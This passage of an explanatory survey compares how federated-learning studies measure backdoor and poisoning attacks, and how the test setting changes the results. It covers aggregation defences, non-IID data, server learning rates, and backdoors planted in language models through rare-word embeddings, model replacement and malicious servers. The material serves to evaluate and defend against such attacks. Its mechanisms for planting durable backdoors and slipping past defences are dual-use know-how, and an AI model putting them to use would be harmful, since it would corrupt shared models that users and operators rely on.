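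The distinction matters for judging a defence, though not to someone who receives a wrong answer. An aggregation rule can only remove the effect of malicious updates. If a clean model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%, a rule that blocks every malicious update still leaves it at 60%.

### Three measures that disagree

Dao and colleagues began each attack on a model that had already converged. For CIFAR-10, they trained the model for 2,000 rounds without an attacker. Before testing a defence, they added 300 attack-free rounds with that defence in place so that the model could adjust to it.

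The attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, whose data are non-IID (α = 0.5). The server samples ten clients at random per round, so about a third of the rounds include no compromised client. When sampled, a compromised client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and the researchers track the model for another 300.

They report three figures:

- Mean ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A backdoor takes time to form, so an average over the whole attack would understate its strength.
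- Highest ASR is the best result in any round.
- Lifespan uses a threshold of 50%.

The table gives results for a fixed 5-by-5-pixel pattern on CIFAR-10. It includes two rules not discussed earlier: FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, and the robust learning rate, which reverses a parameter's change when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Aggregation rule | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
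|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100% | 97 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |

Mean ASR is almost equal under plain averaging and the median, but the highest ASR is 20 points higher under the median. The backdoor's lifespan was only 6 rounds under the median, compared with 263 under plain averaging. Lifespan matters to an operator who expects to find and expel the attacker. If the attack never stops, lifespan is irrelevant and the two rules offer about the same protection.

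The highest ASR can come from a single lucky round, so it favours attacks whose success varies widely between rounds. It was 12 points above the mean ASR under plain averaging and 31 points above it under median aggregation. If ASR under median aggregation also varied widely after the attack, it would have fallen below 50% sooner than a steadier ASR with the same average.

The results for the robust learning rate are hard to interpret. The lifespan of 97 may count every round after the attack stopped in which ASR was above 50%. If it were an unbroken run starting when the attack stopped, ASR would have had to jump from around 11% to above 50% at that moment.

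The model may also have been unstable. In a separate test without an attack, training with this rule reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. A model that inaccurate could label nearly every input as t in some rounds, giving an ASR of 100% without a working backdoor.

### What a lifespan of 0 or 299 means

Lifespan combines how strong a backdoor was with how quickly it faded. Suppose the ASR is A when the attack stops, and honest training then removes a tenth of the excess over b in each round. After n rounds the ASR is

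b + (A − b) · 0.9ⁿ.

The rate of fading is always the same, but the lifespan at a 50% threshold varies enormously.

| ASR when the attack stops, A | Clean model's rate, b | Rounds until ASR is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 6 |
| 55% | 0% | 1 |
| 49% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 45% | 21 |
| 100% | 60% | Never |

A lifespan of 0 may therefore mean only that the backdoor barely reached the threshold. In Dao and colleagues' test of the edge-case attack under plain averaging, the ASR averaged 46.6% and peaked at 50.5%, and the lifespan was 0. The lifespan would still have been 0 if the ASR had stayed at 49% for the next 300 rounds. The fixed-pattern backdoor also had a lifespan of 0 under Krum, but it never worked on more than 20.2% of inputs.

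A lifespan of 299, the maximum, means the backdoor was still above the threshold when observation ended. A3FL has this value under plain averaging, and IBA has it under seven of the eight rules on CIFAR-10. Statisticians call such a value censored, because the true lifespan is at least 299 but could be much larger. An average that treats censored lifespans as complete is too low.

Even "at least 299" may be wrong for IBA. If its triggers fool a clean model 60% of the time, ASR stays above 50% after honest training has erased the backdoor. A 50% threshold can't measure how long a backdoor lasts unless b is well below 50%.

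The Reddit results are also censored. Dao and colleagues used scaled updates to attack a word-prediction model for 200 rounds, and ASR stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds they measured afterwards. This is not good evidence that the effect was permanent.

### Other windows and thresholds

Two studies from 2026 measure durability in other ways. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One of four clients changed the labels on dark scenes of these events to "normal". The trigger was therefore low light, which occurs naturally. Only videos of real incidents counted in the success rate.

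Bouchiha and colleagues had to adapt their measures to a federation without a shared model. Each client keeps its own model and averages it with its neighbours' models, so the backdoor has a separate success rate on each client. They report the highest rate among the honest clients, and measure the backdoor's lifespan by when that rate falls below a threshold such as 50%.

| Study | Measure of success | Measure of durability |
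|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | Mean of the last 30 attack rounds, and the highest in any round | Rounds above 50%, out of 300 |
| Liu and colleagues | ASR straight after the attack | ASR 40, 80 and 120 rounds later |
| Qin and colleagues | Mean of the ten rounds after the attack | ASR followed to round 2,000 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Highest success rate | Rounds at or above, or until below, several thresholds from 50% down to 20% |
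| Bouchiha and colleagues | Highest ASR among honest clients | Rounds until that rate is below about 50%, and the rate when training ends |

Qin and colleagues start their average after the attack, so it already includes some fading. The fixed pattern under the median fell below 50% within a few rounds, so their average for it would probably be lower than Dao and colleagues' mean.

Liu and colleagues avoid thresholds by reporting ASR at fixed times. On CIFAR-10, their attack had an ASR of 79.5% after 120 rounds, compared with 70.7% for the older divided-trigger attack, DBA. The difference is about nine points, but both attacks would have survived the full 120 rounds under a 50% threshold and only the new one under a 75% threshold.

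A falling ASR can also cross a threshold several times, and papers use the word "lifespan" for three different counts: the rounds in the first unbroken run above the threshold, all the rounds above it, and the rounds that pass before ASR is below it for good. Suppose ASR is 60%, 48%, 55%, 52%, 45% and 51% in the six rounds after an attack, then stays at 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the three counts are one, four and six rounds. Each count is always at least as large as the one before it.

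Kaur and colleagues report the second and third figures for the same runs. The table averages their results for intermittent attacks when the server used FedAvg.

| Threshold | Rounds at or above it | Rounds until the rate "falls and remains" below it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 20 |
| 40% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 137 | 33 |
| 25% | 336 | 120 |

The bottom two rows are impossible if taken literally, because a success rate that stays below 25% after 120 rounds can't be at or above 25% for 336 rounds. The right-hand column probably uses smoothing, as its minimum of 20 corresponds to the first measurement window. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure, 336.

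The threshold matters even more than the method of counting. Lowering it from 50% to 25% raises the count from 3 rounds to 336. After the attack, the success rate fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 6 points. A rate that fluctuated that much around a steady 23% would exceed 25% in about 336 of the 919 remaining rounds and 30% in about 113.

Most of the counted rounds could therefore reflect a steady level rather than a slowly fading backdoor. Kaur and colleagues argue that a backdoor can settle at such a level and remain active. But an unattacked model also misses some incidents in dark video, and their counts don't subtract those misses. If the unattacked model's miss rate is close to 23%, the 336 rounds mostly reflect ordinary errors.

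Their comparison of attack patterns is more consistent across measures. Under FedAvg, intermittent attacks lasted longer than continuous ones, at 336 rounds versus 301 using the 25% threshold and 120 versus 82 using the final fall. Under FedProx, a variant that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, both measures slightly favoured continuous attacks. The claim that intermittent attacks last longer therefore holds only for FedAvg in these tests.

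A defence can also lower the peak without shortening the lifespan. Bouchiha and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100, where IBA's highest ASR was lower than on CIFAR-10 under most defences, but its lifespan still exceeded 40 rounds under nearly all of them. They warn that the lower peak gives a misleading impression of robustness. In their tests of different network shapes, they mark runs as censored if ASR didn't fall below the threshold before training ended.

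### Success rates for individual clients

Even when all clients use one shared model, the backdoor's success rate differs between clients because their test inputs differ. The differences can be larger when each client adapts the model to its own data.

Lai and colleagues measured these differences for an attack in which the compromised clients all pull the shared model towards one backdoored model trained in advance. Each compromised client sends a randomly chosen fraction of the difference between that model and the current shared model. The researchers ranked the honest clients by the sum of their accuracy and the attack's success rate on them. These are the results on FEMNIST handwriting, with a defence that clips updates and adds noise.

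| Honest clients, by rank | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5% |
| Next 24% | 67.1% |
| Next 25% | 58.2% |
| Bottom half | 31.6% |

The average over all of them works out to about 47%. A study that reported only this average and used a 50% threshold for success would count the attack as a failure, even though the average for the more affected half was above 60%. In tests with 0.5% of clients compromised, the overall rate was lower, but the most affected quarter of honest clients still averaged 86%.

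But ranking clients by their results exaggerates the differences between them. Each FEMNIST client here has roughly 36 test examples, 15% of its total of about 237. If every client had a true rate of 50%, chance alone would put the top 1% at about 72% and the bottom half at about 43%. The measured spread is wider than that, so some of it is probably real.

Lai and colleagues attribute the differences to data, because clients whose mix of labels resembled the attacker's were more affected. Their formula may also contribute, because a client with many class 0 images can have high accuracy and a high measured success rate without a backdoor, which moves it up the ranking. Both problems would disappear if the evaluation left out class 0 and used one half of each client's test data to choose the groups and the other half to measure them.

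### Adding accuracy and success together

A single score that combines accuracy and ASR is tempting. Zhang and colleagues define one for their FLPoison benchmark:

targeted attack impact = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + ASR.

A higher score is supposed to mean a more effective attack. The table applies the formula to their MNIST averages, using 95.1% as the accuracy without an attack. BadNets is a simple attack in which compromised clients train on images with a fixed pattern.

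| Attack | Accuracy | ASR | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.2% | 73.3% | 1.72 |
| DBA | 93.3% | 39.6% | 1.38 |
| Model replacement | 69.9% | 58.4% | 1.32 |

DBA and model replacement have similar scores but behave very differently. DBA reduced accuracy by less than two points, which an operator would probably not notice, but its trigger failed more often than it worked. Model replacement had a higher ASR but reduced accuracy by 25 points, which would be hard to miss.

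The scale also has an awkward starting point, since an attack that does nothing scores 1 + b, or slightly more than 1. An attack that makes the model label every image t scores about 1.11, because its ASR of 100% more than makes up for its accuracy falling to 10%. The formula therefore ranks a ruined model above an intact one, although neither contains a useful backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues score defences with relative accuracy plus 1 − ASR, so the best possible score is 2. Only two defences reached about 1.75 in their FedOpt tests. Such a score could mean that the defence preserved all the accuracy but left an ASR of 25%, or that it stopped every backdoor but lost a quarter of the accuracy.

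Averaging hides further differences, as it does for accuracy. DBA's 39.6% is an average over four pairings of training algorithm and data split, whose individual averages range from 18.4% to 59.1%.

Reporting the two numbers separately avoids these problems. If researchers need a ranking, they can set a limit on lost accuracy and compare ASR only among the attacks that stay within it. With a limit of five points, BadNets ranks above DBA, and model replacement is excluded because it exceeds the limit.

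## How the test setting changes the measured result

Two studies can get very different results even with the same attack, aggregation rule and measure. For example, Dao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with a fixed pixel pattern while the server used the trimmed mean. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 82.6% when compromised clients attacked over many rounds, but 0.8% when they attacked in a single round with scaled-up updates.

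Most settings affect the result in one of two ways. Some change how much honest clients' updates differ from one another, which affects how easily a malicious update can pass as honest. Others change how much honest training happens between attacks, which affects how much of the damage that training repairs.

### Dataset and model

Khan and colleagues had a fifth of the clients use the Fang attack against the trimmed mean. With FedAvg, the MNIST model's accuracy fell by less than 1% according to one passage of the paper, and from 98% to 96% according to another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by as much as 50%.

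They attribute the difference to the complexity of the task. On an easy task, honest clients send similar updates, so an attacker can shift the trimmed mean only slightly. MNIST digits are also easy to tell apart, so moderate errors in the model's parameters probably don't change its predictions.

An easy dataset can make a defence look perfect. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes the clients whose updates differ most from the prediction. In Khan and colleagues' tests, it caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with no false alarms, but caught none on the FEMNIST handwriting data.

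However, MNIST is not always the safer dataset. The table shows the effect of the Min-Max attack in the FedSGD runs of FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Accuracies are averaged over the defences.

| Dataset and split | Without attack | Under Min-Max | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 96.9% | 87.2% | 9.7 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 93.7% | 27.6% | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 74.7% | 67.1% | 7.6 |
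| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 63.0% | 49.9% | 13.1 |

Accuracy fell more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in both splits, and the drop was five times as large on non-IID data. The benchmark's settings list both 24 of 50 and 4 of 20 compromised clients, so a larger share of attackers may explain part of the gap. Either way, MNIST's robustness in Khan and colleagues' tests also depended on the other settings.

For backdoors, the dataset can change which attack looks strongest. These are Dao and colleagues' mean ASRs under plain averaging.

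| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| DBA (divided trigger) | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Edge cases | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA (optimised trigger) | 100% | 97.6% |

A3FL did far better than the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 and far worse on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues attribute this to FEMNIST's small greyscale images, which give an attacker less room to optimise a trigger. The two tests also differed in how many clients the server sampled per round, with 30 on FEMNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Since a tenth of all clients were compromised in both tests, about a third of the CIFAR-10 rounds included no compromised clients, compared with about one in 25 on FEMNIST.

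Larger models and more varied data also make attackers harder to detect. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences that try to identify malicious clients before the server combines the updates. The attack was DBA, 30% of the participating clients were malicious, and the server sampled 25 of 100 clients per round. A defence succeeded if it kept the ASR below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than three points.

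Almost every defence failed on CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but many more images and greater variety. On CIFAR-10, defences also failed more often with ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 than with the smaller ResNet-18. On a harder task, honest clients' models diverge more from one another, so a malicious model stands out less.

### How unevenly the clients' data are divided

Khan and colleagues also compared two ways of making Fashion-MNIST non-IID, a Dirichlet split and the method Fang and colleagues used. The second method divides the clients into ten groups and gives each group a larger share of one class. That share is called the bias, and at a bias of 0.1 the data are IID. The table gives accuracies under the trimmed mean.

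| Split | Without attack | Under the Fang attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, bias 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Grouped, bias 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% | 27 |

The most uneven Dirichlet split gave slightly better accuracy than the most uneven grouped split when there was no attack, but 16 points lower accuracy under attack. A split that seems harmless in ordinary training can therefore make the model much easier to attack.

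Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to clients in the same group having similar data, which makes their updates cluster together even when the groups differ. In the Dirichlet split, the data differs from client to client, so the honest updates are more spread out. The Dirichlet split also gave clients datasets of very different sizes, while the grouped split kept them almost equal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label mix.

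Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stronger attack, adapted to the trimmed mean, lowered accuracy to 51% at α = 0.1, increasing the accuracy loss from 27 points to 35.

The Min-Max results on MNIST have the same explanation. The largest distance between two honest updates limits how far the attacker can shift the malicious update, so the attacker can shift it further when clients' data differ more.

Gaussian noise is a useful comparison because its size doesn't depend on the honest updates. In the same FedSGD runs on MNIST, noise lowered average accuracy by 38.9 points on IID data but only 27.5 on non-IID data. Non-IID data mainly help attacks that exploit disagreement among honest clients.

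Non-IID data has a less consistent effect on backdoor attacks. In FLPoison's FedSGD runs on MNIST, moving from IID to non-IID data raised the ASR of BadNets, the simple fixed-pattern attack, from 50.1% to 89.8%, but lowered DBA's from 45.1% to 18.4%. Zhang and colleagues found no clear overall trend.

Ye and colleagues tested several kinds of skew separately. Adding different amounts of noise to different clients' images barely affected the defences, while unequal dataset sizes weakened some of them. Differences in the mix of labels weakened the defences most. With α = 0.1, for instance, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 91.9% under the clustering defence FLAME.

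Label skew is so disruptive partly because it changes some of the same parameters as a backdoor. The last layer of a network turns internal features into labels, so a backdoor changes that layer strongly. A client whose data is mostly cats and dogs also sends an unusual update for that layer. A defence that examines only the last layer can't easily distinguish this client from an attacker.

The defences' assumptions failed completely in an extreme case where Ye and colleagues gave each honest client images from a single class and had the malicious clients use the edge-case attack. FLDetector then rated the malicious clients as more predictable than the honest ones. The shared model learned little from the honest clients because their updates conflicted, and more from the attackers because theirs agreed.

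Only FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, succeeded in that extreme case, because the attackers all had similar data. In the main tests with label skew, where the attackers' labels differed, FoolsGold failed and the attack success rate stayed above 92%. An attacker could probably defeat it in the extreme case too by adding a little noise to each malicious update.

Ye and colleagues found that FLAME begins to fail on CIFAR-10 at around α = 0.4, but this threshold does not hold in every setting. Dao and colleagues tested FLAME against DBA on the same dataset, with the same type of network and a nominal α of 0.5, which should be on the safe side of the threshold. FLAME caught only 36% of the malicious updates, and the ASR was 49.6%.

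How the attackers train may explain some of this disagreement. With two classes per client, Ye and colleagues found that FLAME failed when malicious clients trained for one local epoch (a pass over their data) but succeeded when they trained for three or more. FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and succeeded at 40%. More intensive poisoning makes an update more distinctive, so aggressive attackers can be easier to detect in a test than cautious ones.

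### The training algorithm

Khan and colleagues argue that slow training algorithms make attacks look stronger. They cite an earlier experiment in which the Fang attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. In their own 50-round FedAvg run, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

These figures come from different set-ups, but Khan and colleagues' own FedSGD run on MNIST showed an effect in the same direction, a fall from 92% to 80%. They reason that faster training gives the attacker fewer rounds to do damage.

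McMahan and colleagues reached 99% on MNIST with FedSGD, so a run that ends at 92% without an attack has probably not finished learning. Part of the 12-point loss may therefore also be a delay that more training would make up. A FedAvg model that has already converged would not have this delay.

FLPoison suggests that the number of rounds does not fully explain the difference. Its MNIST runs lasted 500 rounds under both algorithms, with five local epochs per round in FedOpt. Under sign flipping, average accuracy on IID data was still only 51.5% with FedSGD, compared with 81.4% with FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the extra local training, which makes honest updates more stable and large deviations easier to detect.

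One study concludes that every convergence-inhibition attack is stronger under FedSGD, but its results include an exception. On IID MNIST, the A Little Is Enough attack was stronger under FedOpt, where accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 88.7% under FedSGD. A different share of attackers in the two sets of runs could also affect these comparisons.

Most backdoors worked better with several local steps. In FedSGD, a compromised client computes one gradient from a mix of ordinary and triggered examples. That gradient trades off the two tasks, and the client sends it without correcting its side effects. With several steps, the first might teach the model the trigger but spoil some ordinary answers, which later steps can repair. The client then sends an update towards a model that does both tasks well.

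Across six backdoor attacks, two datasets and two data splits, FedOpt gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than FedSGD in 16 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for Neurotoxin on IID MNIST, where average ASR rose from 15.2% under FedSGD to 74.6% under FedOpt, and main-task accuracy rose from 83.6% to 97.4%. On IID CIFAR-10, however, Neurotoxin's ASR fell from 26.8% under FedSGD to 17.2% under FedOpt.

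### When the attackers take part

Switching from an attack over many rounds to an attack in one round can reverse the ranking of defences. This table gives Dao and colleagues' mean ASRs for the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10.

| Aggregation rule | Multi-shot | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
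| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

The multi-shot figures come from the 300-round attack with random sampling. In the single-shot test, the compromised clients attacked in only one round and scaled up their updates to replace the model. The tests therefore differ in both the number of attack rounds and the scaling, and the scaling explains much of the result.

The trimmed mean discards a scaled update and norm clipping shrinks it, but both let small, repeated updates through. Krum usually ignores an unscaled malicious update because other updates lie closer together. Dao and colleagues think Krum failed in the single-shot test because the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another. On handwritten characters, however, the single-shot attack success rate under Krum was only 0.6%.

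In studies where attackers take part repeatedly, a compromised client may appear at fixed intervals, all the attackers may take part in every round, or the server may sample them at random. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) uses fixed intervals for its main comparisons because the results varied less between runs.

Having the attacker take part at fixed intervals removes some of the long gaps in which a backdoor can fade. Suppose one client in 100 is compromised and the server randomly samples ten per round. The attacker takes part once every ten rounds on average, but about 12% of the waits last more than 20 rounds. If honest training removes a tenth of the backdoor's remaining effect each round, 35% of the effect is left after ten rounds and only 12% after 20.

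### Retests of DBA

In the original DBA study, splitting the trigger among the attackers worked better than keeping it whole, but Dao and colleagues found the opposite. With random sampling and the same total number of trigger pixels, DBA's mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the whole trigger.

Dao and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing. In the original multi-shot tests, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so the model learned every part of the trigger together. Under random sampling, the model may learn one part and partly forget it before the next arrives. When they restored the original pattern of participation, DBA became more successful and lasted longer.

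Yoo and Kwak found a similar result with text. They adapted DBA by giving each attacker different trigger words. With about ten rounds between attacks, the model didn't retain the backdoor, and the attack did even worse under random sampling.

Timing may not be the only reason, though. In FLPoison, every client takes part in every round, which should suit DBA. Yet DBA's average ASR was far below that of BadNets on MNIST and also lower on CIFAR-10 (63.3% versus 74.2%). These results show that simultaneous participation doesn't guarantee an advantage, but they are averages over many defences, so they don't directly contradict the original study.

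### Shared data and retests of durable attacks

Another easily overlooked setting is whether the attackers train on the same poisoned data. Dao and colleagues found that the benefit of two attacks meant to make backdoors last longer depended on this. Neurotoxin avoids parameters that honest training changes often, and Chameleon, a 2023 attack, adapts the backdoor to related "peer images".

Dao and colleagues explain that attackers with different data choose different parts of the model to change. Suppose one Neurotoxin attacker finds that honest training rarely changes parameters 1 to 100, and another selects parameters 80 to 180. Their combined attack covers more parameters, including some that honest clients do change, so later honest updates are more likely to disturb the backdoor. When attackers share a dataset, they choose similar parameters and their updates reinforce one another.

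Dao and colleagues used separate datasets in their main tests because each compromised client would normally hold its own data. But their attacker fully controls these clients and can share triggers and model updates among them, so it could presumably share training examples too. Testing with separate datasets is a useful check on Neurotoxin and Chameleon, but it isn't clearly more realistic than testing with shared data.

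They also found that Neurotoxin's original evaluation used the same dataset for poisoning and testing, which could inflate the ASR if the model memorised particular examples. FLPoison offers limited evidence on Neurotoxin's main claim because it measures the ASR but not the backdoor's lifespan. Neurotoxin's average ASR in that benchmark was 52.2% on MNIST and 25.5% on CIFAR-10, well below BadNets on both.

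### The server's learning rate

Dao and colleagues found that a higher server learning rate, η, made the fixed-pattern backdoor form faster and reach a higher ASR during the attack. It also made the backdoor disappear faster afterwards. At η = 0.1, the backdoor formed slowly but lasted longer.

The one-parameter model reproduces both effects. If, at η = 1, the attacker moves the parameter by 0.2 per round and honest training removes a tenth of the displacement, the displacement approaches 2. At η = 0.1, the attacker moves it by 0.02 and honest training removes a hundredth, so the displacement still approaches 2, but ten times more slowly.

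| | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement after 50 attack rounds | 1.99 | 0.79 |
| Displacement after 300 attack rounds | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Rounds of honest training to remove half | 7 | 69 |

A short test at a low learning rate can make an attack look weak, while a test of its lifespan at the same rate makes it look durable. Neither result shows how the attack would perform at another rate. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise, based on tests of the fixed pattern under plain averaging.

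In these experiments, every defence that uses a server learning rate has η set to 0.1. This makes those defences easier to compare with one another, but not with defences that lack one. Lifespans are especially hard to compare because the server learning rate strongly affects them.

### From images to language

Results on image tasks don't reliably predict results on language models. In two studies of small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, the same attack succeeded in one and failed in the other.

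Dao and colleagues trained ALBERT to classify tweets as positive or negative, then attacked it with model replacement, which scales up a malicious update. The trigger was a fixed sentence at the start of the tweet. The attack success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Main-task accuracy fell by more than three percentage points when the attack began, then gradually recovered.

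Yoo and Kwak used model replacement on DistilBERT, a similar small model, which was being trained to sort news posts into 20 topics. The model learned neither the main task nor the backdoor. They suggest that transformers may be especially sensitive to scaled updates, but the ALBERT result counts against this as a general rule.

The timing of the attack and how often malicious clients took part could instead explain the difference in results. Model replacement works best late in training. Dao and colleagues trained ALBERT for 2,000 rounds before the attack, and about five of the 50 clients in each round were malicious. Yoo and Kwak's whole run lasted 50 rounds, with one malicious client about every ten rounds. The tweet task also has only two labels, so even a clean model will give many triggered tweets the attacker's label.

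Attackers can use a kind of trigger in text that has no close equivalent in images. In Yoo and Kwak's attack, the triggers are very rare words, and the attacker changes only the embeddings of those words, which are the parameters that represent them. Honest clients rarely have these words in their data, so their updates barely change these embeddings. Averaging the updates on the server weakens the malicious change, but honest training does little to reverse it.

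The rest of the model still changes, so an embedding that works in one round may fail a few rounds later. To prevent this, the attacker fits the embedding to several past versions of the shared model at once. The final success rates on the news task, with 1% of clients compromised, were as follows.

| Dirichlet α | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (most even) | 86.9% |
| 5 | 92.4% |
| 1 (most uneven) | 98.4% |

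More uneven data helped the attacker here. Yoo and Kwak saw no clear effect on a two-label sentiment task, where the attack's success rate was already close to 100%.

The rare-word attack also changes which defences look effective. Norm clipping hardly lowered the final success rate unless the threshold was tight enough to reduce ordinary accuracy. The median worked much better because almost every honest client sends a value close to zero for a rare word's embedding, which keeps the median close to zero. But the median did no better than a plain average against Dao and colleagues' pixel pattern on CIFAR-10. That attack changes parameters that honest clients also use, so those clients' values are spread out and the median offers less protection.

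For models that write text, the result also depends on how researchers score an answer. Yoo and Kwak trained a headline-writing model to produce one chosen headline whenever the trigger words appeared. With 3% of clients compromised, it produced the exact headline 63% of the time but scored 0.81 on ROUGE, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. With 5% compromised, the figures were 85% and 0.98.

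Khan and colleagues tested convergence inhibition on a language model trained on Stack Overflow posts. They found that the Fang attack did substantial damage under plain averaging when 20% of clients were compromised, but had no effect when fewer than 2% were. They contrast this with earlier image tests in which far fewer attackers reduced accuracy. But those tests used an attack with enormous updates, so the difference may come from the attack as well as the type of data.

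Recent work has begun to test larger language models, but with different kinds of attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests backdoors in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two models with about eight billion parameters, which clients jointly train to answer questions. The attacker is the server, which reconstructs training text from a fifth of the clients' gradients and uses it to build a poisoned dataset. The poisoned models' answers were nearly as good as those of clean models. A malicious server is a serious threat, but it can change the shared model directly, so its success is weak evidence about whether one client's update can survive aggregation.

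*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which the poisoned examples were spread among honest clients. Less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, but the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 85%. Existing defences failed to stop the attack because they look for a few unusual clients. When many clients hold a little poisoned data, each update carries part of the backdoor and none looks unusual. Averaging doesn't dilute the backdoor either, because the updates all change the model in the same direction. This mechanism isn't specific to language, so a similar attack might work on images.

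Many clients train large models with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This may limit some earlier attacks on text. If the word embeddings are fixed, a compromised client can't plant Yoo and Kwak's backdoor by sending a new embedding for a rare word. It would have to use the added parameters, which every client trains, so updates from honest clients might erase the backdoor sooner.

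## Do laboratory results apply to deployed systems?

Most of the attacks described so far worked in simulations where the attacker held between 1% and 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could hold such a share of a large deployed federation, so convergence-inhibition attacks pose little danger to one. Their argument runs as follows:

- A cross-device federation samples a small fraction of its clients each round, so many rounds include no compromised client.
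- Breaking into devices and keeping control of them is expensive.
- An attacker can therefore reach at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires deeper access. Attack papers commonly assume 20% to 50%.
- At these realistic shares, plain averaging still produces an accurate model, and a cheap defence such as norm clipping prevents most of the remaining damage.

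Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones.

### What a share of the clients costs

An attacker could gain control of clients by buying phones for about $25 each and taking over their operating systems, renting a network of hacked devices, or building one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much access could make money more directly through stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of clients, but would probably control the server too.

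The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from measured attacks. The cost argument also limits the number of devices an attacker can control, not their share of all devices. The costs in the table are $25 multiplied by the number of phones needed, with all other costs left out.

| Compromised share | Federation of 10,000 | Federation of 1 million | Federation of 1 billion |
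|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 phone, $25 | 100 phones, $2,500 | 100,000 phones, $2.5 million |
| 0.1% | 10 phones, $250 | 1,000 phones, $25,000 | 1 million phones, $25 million |
| 20% | 2,000 phones, $50,000 | 200,000 phones, $5 million | 200 million phones, $5 billion |

Few attackers could afford 20% of a billion devices. In a federation of 10,000, which still counts as cross-device, 20% is 2,000 phones, and an attacker would probably spend more on engineers than on phones. Attackers who own their phones can also keep them plugged in and on wi-fi, so that they are eligible for training more often. If ordinary phones are eligible a quarter of the time and the attacker's phones always are, an attacker with 0.01% of the devices has about 0.04% of the eligible ones.

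Software that imitates clients would be cheaper still. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume there are no fake clients, arguing that an operator who can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their limits then depend on identity checks they didn't test. They themselves cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.

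### Plain averaging at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested three tasks: FEMNIST (handwriting) with 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 with 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records) with 5,000. They report these accuracies under plain averaging in their paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
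| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. This fits its results for data poisoning, where the largest accuracy loss is 2 points, but not those for model poisoning, which lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by 10 points, a 60% increase in errors. In its example of a handwriting model, the paper treats a loss of 3 to 7 points as significant for a deployed service.

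For FEMNIST, the paper's results section instead reports a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, starting from 82.3%. The introduction is more likely to be right that model poisoning did more harm, because it also did more harm on the other two datasets. In either version, one of the two attacks causes a loss that would count as significant by the paper's example.

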